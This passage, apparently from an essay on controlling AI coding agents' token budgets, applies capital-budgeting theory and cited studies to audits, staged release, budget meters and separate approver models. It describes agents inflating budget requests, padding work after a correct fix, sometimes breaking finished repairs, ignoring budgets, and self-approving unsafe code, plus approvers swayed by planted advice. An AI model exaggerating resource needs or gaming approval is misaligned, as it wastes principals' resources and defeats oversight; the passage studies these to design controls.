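Suppose half of the 100 repairs are small. The company grants 20,000 tokens freely and audits some of the requests for 40,000. If an agent caught making a false request would lose nine times what it stood to gain, the company needs to audit 10% of these requests, by the earlier formula. An audit that repeats the repair uses 40,000 tokens, so auditing uses an average of 4,000 tokens per request, while each larger repair is worth 10,000 more than it uses. The company recovers 0.3 million of the 0.5 million tokens it lost under the cap. If the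 agent would lose only as much as it stood to gain, the company would have to audit half of the requests. Auditing would then use an average of 20,000 tokens per request, which is more than the larger repairs gain, so the company would do better to keep the rigid cap.

Some misallocation remains even under the best procedure. Harris and Raviv found that firms can invest too little when capital is productive and too much when it isn't. In *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (1998), they also found that headquarters should leave more decisions to managers when projects cost more to investigate, assuming both want similar things.

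*Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) extends the 1996 model to a manager who finds new projects over time. Headquarters gives the manager a spending account and refills it over time. The manager pays for small projects from the account without an audit. Large projects go to headquarters, which audits them and, if the claim is true, pays the full amount without drawing on the account. A manager who overspends on small projects has less for later ones, and headquarters saves its audits for the projects where exaggeration would be most expensive.

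Like other threats to cut later budgets, this works better on a supplier or a supervisor agent with a continuing budget than on a coding agent that starts afresh on each job. But the balance still limits how much any agent can waste.

### Releasing the budget in stages

The company can also grant part of the budget first and release more when it sees progress. Suppose an agent needs 20,000 tokens and asks for 40,000. If the company grants all 40,000 at once, the agent has 20,000 to spare. If the company releases 10,000 at a time and stops once the repair passes its tests, the agent never has more than one instalment to spare, so it gains much less by inflating its first request, unless it drags out the work.

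*Multi-stage Capital Budgeting with Delayed Consumption of Slack*, by Baiman, Heinle and Saouma, studies a related effect in research projects. A manager who pads the budget with lavish offices loses them if the firm abandons the project early. They found that the firm should commit in advance to a rule for when to continue the project, based on the manager's first request. Under the best rule, the firm sometimes continues a project that will lose money from then on and sometimes drops one that would have been profitable.

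Small first instalments can also encourage the low opening bids described earlier. To prevent this, the company can limit the total to what the repair is worth at the time it approves the first instalment. It must then keep to that limit even when a nearly finished repair needs only another 5,000 tokens.

Staged release also rewards agents for looking busy. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved every version of the code that agents produced while fixing real bugs, and later ran hidden tests on each. In the study's main comparisons, 35–60% of the steps in a typical successful run came after the code was correct. The figure was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. Agents spent most of these extra steps running tests and inspecting files. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct repair, the agent later broke it and submitted a faulty version.

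The agents couldn't see the hidden tests, so some checking was sensible. But a company that released more tokens whenever an agent ran tests would pay for a lot of work on finished repairs. If training rewarded agents for getting those tokens, they might learn to run even more tests.

Early activity also poorly predicts whether a run will succeed. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 coding runs. In the largest collection, 88% of the runs still active after 20,000 tokens had already executed a test. The researchers took pairs of runs on the same task, one of which later succeeded, and tried to pick the successful one from the first 20,000 tokens of each. Every method, including a small language model trained for the purpose, did about as well as chance. After 60,000 tokens, they could pick the successful run 56% of the time.

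Restarting unpromising runs didn't help either. In replays with 75,000 tokens per task, agents in the largest collection solved 46% of tasks when left to continue, and 42% when the researchers restarted the half of active runs that looked least promising after 20,000 tokens. Instalments should therefore be large enough for an agent to produce something the company can test.

### A budget meter and an unused request tool

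An agent that could judge when more tokens are worthwhile would need less outside control. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) tested whether agents can make that judgment. Ramp sells spending controls, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that agents need them.

Ramp had GPT-5.4 fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. Ramp added a running count of tokens used and remaining to the agent's instructions, with a warning that the task would fail if the agent exceeded the budget. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. The running count didn't meaningfully change success rates, average token use or the number of turns. Telling the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens had no visible effect either.

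Ramp then gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget, but the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns. An agent that never asks has no chance to exaggerate, so this isn't evidence of honesty. Ramp also found that at least 50 of the runs that reached the 50,000-token limit would have succeeded with more tokens, so the lack of requests doesn't show that the budget was enough.

Ramp made the agent choose, when it reached its budget limit, whether to extend the budget or stop. The agent extended it 97% of the time when extending was the default, and 79% of the time when the instructions presented the two options neutrally. Ramp points out that the agent had no real incentive to stop, since stopping meant abandoning a task it had been told to finish.

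Nabi and colleagues' results support the finding about the meter. With the same cap, agents solved 53.5% of tasks when told nothing about their budget, 57.9% when told their budget, and 60.7% when given an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. The small gain from the budget message may therefore not come from the budget information. A running countdown did no better than an irrelevant message repeated each turn.

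*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with web-search agents. The meter in this study counted searches and page visits, and came with advice on how to behave at different budget levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 14.6% of a set of difficult questions correctly with the meter, compared with 12.6% without it. Agents without the meter often stopped early with most of their budget unused. Searches are easier to count than tokens. The budget was also generous, so the meter may have helped mainly by encouraging agents to continue. However, the researchers didn't compare the meter with an irrelevant message.

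### Handing the decision to a separate model

Models judge their own work leniently, which is one reason not to let agents approve their own extensions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and actions. Models gave the same work better ratings when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own output than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve unsafe code. Simply telling a model that it had written the work made little difference. A company may therefore be able to use the same model as worker and approver if the approver starts a new conversation.

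Ramp tested separate approvers on 100 runs that had reached the token limit. Half would have succeeded with more tokens and half would have failed. The approver saw the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run, but not the agent's opinion of its own progress. It scored 1 for approving a run that succeeded, 0 for approving one that failed, and ½ for refusing. It should therefore approve whenever the chance of success is above 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions:

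| Approver | Workspace only | Told that about half succeed | Given the true probability | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56 | 52 | 100 | 98 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 56 | 100 | 84 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 58 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 60 | 100 | 98 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 62 | 100 | 64 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 | 61 | 100 | 90 | 34 |

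Given the workspace alone, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly beat guessing. Opus 4.7 would have scored 58.5 points over the 100 runs, compared with 50 for approving everything and 75 for a perfect approver. Ramp says four of the models approved almost every time, but its figures imply that all six approved between 53% and 59% of the runs.

The perfect scores in the fourth column show only that the models can compare a probability with 50%. In practice, the hard part is finding the probability. Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest estimating it from the task instead of the agent's recent activity. When the researchers knew how often other attempts at the same task had succeeded, they could tell successful runs from failed ones across different tasks 97% of the time. A company rarely has other attempts at the same bug, and predictions from the bug description alone were only slightly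 better than chance. Predictions based on records of similar bugs would probably be between the two in accuracy.

The last two columns show how easily a brief recommendation from "a colleague" can override the evidence. Warning the approver that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. In one case, Opus 4.7 refused a run on the colleague's advice, though the run would have succeeded. Opus 4.6, which was less affected by advice in general, approved the same run after noting that a repair already existed and that the agent's test scripts had worked.

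The approver should therefore see the task, the current code, the results of tests the company ran itself, and how often similar runs succeeded after an extension. It shouldn't see anyone's recommendation, including the agent's own claim that it is nearly finished. Ramp didn't test how such a claim affects approvers, but it could easily affect them the way a colleague's advice does.

The approver needs to know how many tokens the agent wants, because the amount determines how likely success must be for the extension to be worthwhile. If a repair is worth 50,000 tokens, an extension of 20,000 is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 40%, but one of 40,000 requires a chance above 80%. An agent that needs 20,000 tokens and has a 70% chance of success would get them if it asked honestly, but would be refused if it asked for 40,000. This discourages exaggeration only if the approver estimates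 the chance well and doesn't raise the estimate just because the agent asked for more.

### When agents ask for too little

Strict rules can also stop agents from making requests the company would want to grant. Suppose an agent could submit a repair now with a 60% chance that it works, or use another 10,000 tokens to raise that to 90%. If a working repair is worth 50,000 tokens, the improvement is worth 15,000, which is more than it uses, so the agent should ask. But if a refusal ends the run and discards the work, asking improves the odds of a working repair only when the chance of refusal is below a third. Otherwise, the agent does better to submit the weaker repair.

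The company can avoid this by letting an agent submit what it has after a refusal, so that the agent loses nothing by asking. In Ramp's experiment, agents that ran out of budget couldn't submit their work. Some other coding systems submit whatever the agent has finished by the time it reaches the limit.

Agents sometimes give up even without a strict rule. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The solutions fitted within the models' token limits, but models sometimes abandoned a puzzle because they expected the answer to be too long. This accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

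Models overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24% when they expressed this worry, and underestimated by 19% when they didn't. The researchers asked for these estimates after the model had finished, so the estimates don't prove that overestimating made models give up. Training a model on solutions that didn't express the worry cut the behaviour by more than half.

Agents can also stop early on much larger projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each of two research questions. Both agents could see what they had spent, and the researchers encouraged them to use what remained. Both finished with more than half of the money unspent and hours to spare, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success. Experts who had studied the same questions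 rejected both papers.

Neither study tested whether strict approval makes agents ask for less, so the size of that effect is unknown. A company could measure it by choosing jobs at random, giving the agents on those jobs more tokens than they requested, and telling them to continue. If the improvement in results is worth more than the extra tokens cost, its agents are asking for too little, which the company couldn't learn from their requests alone.
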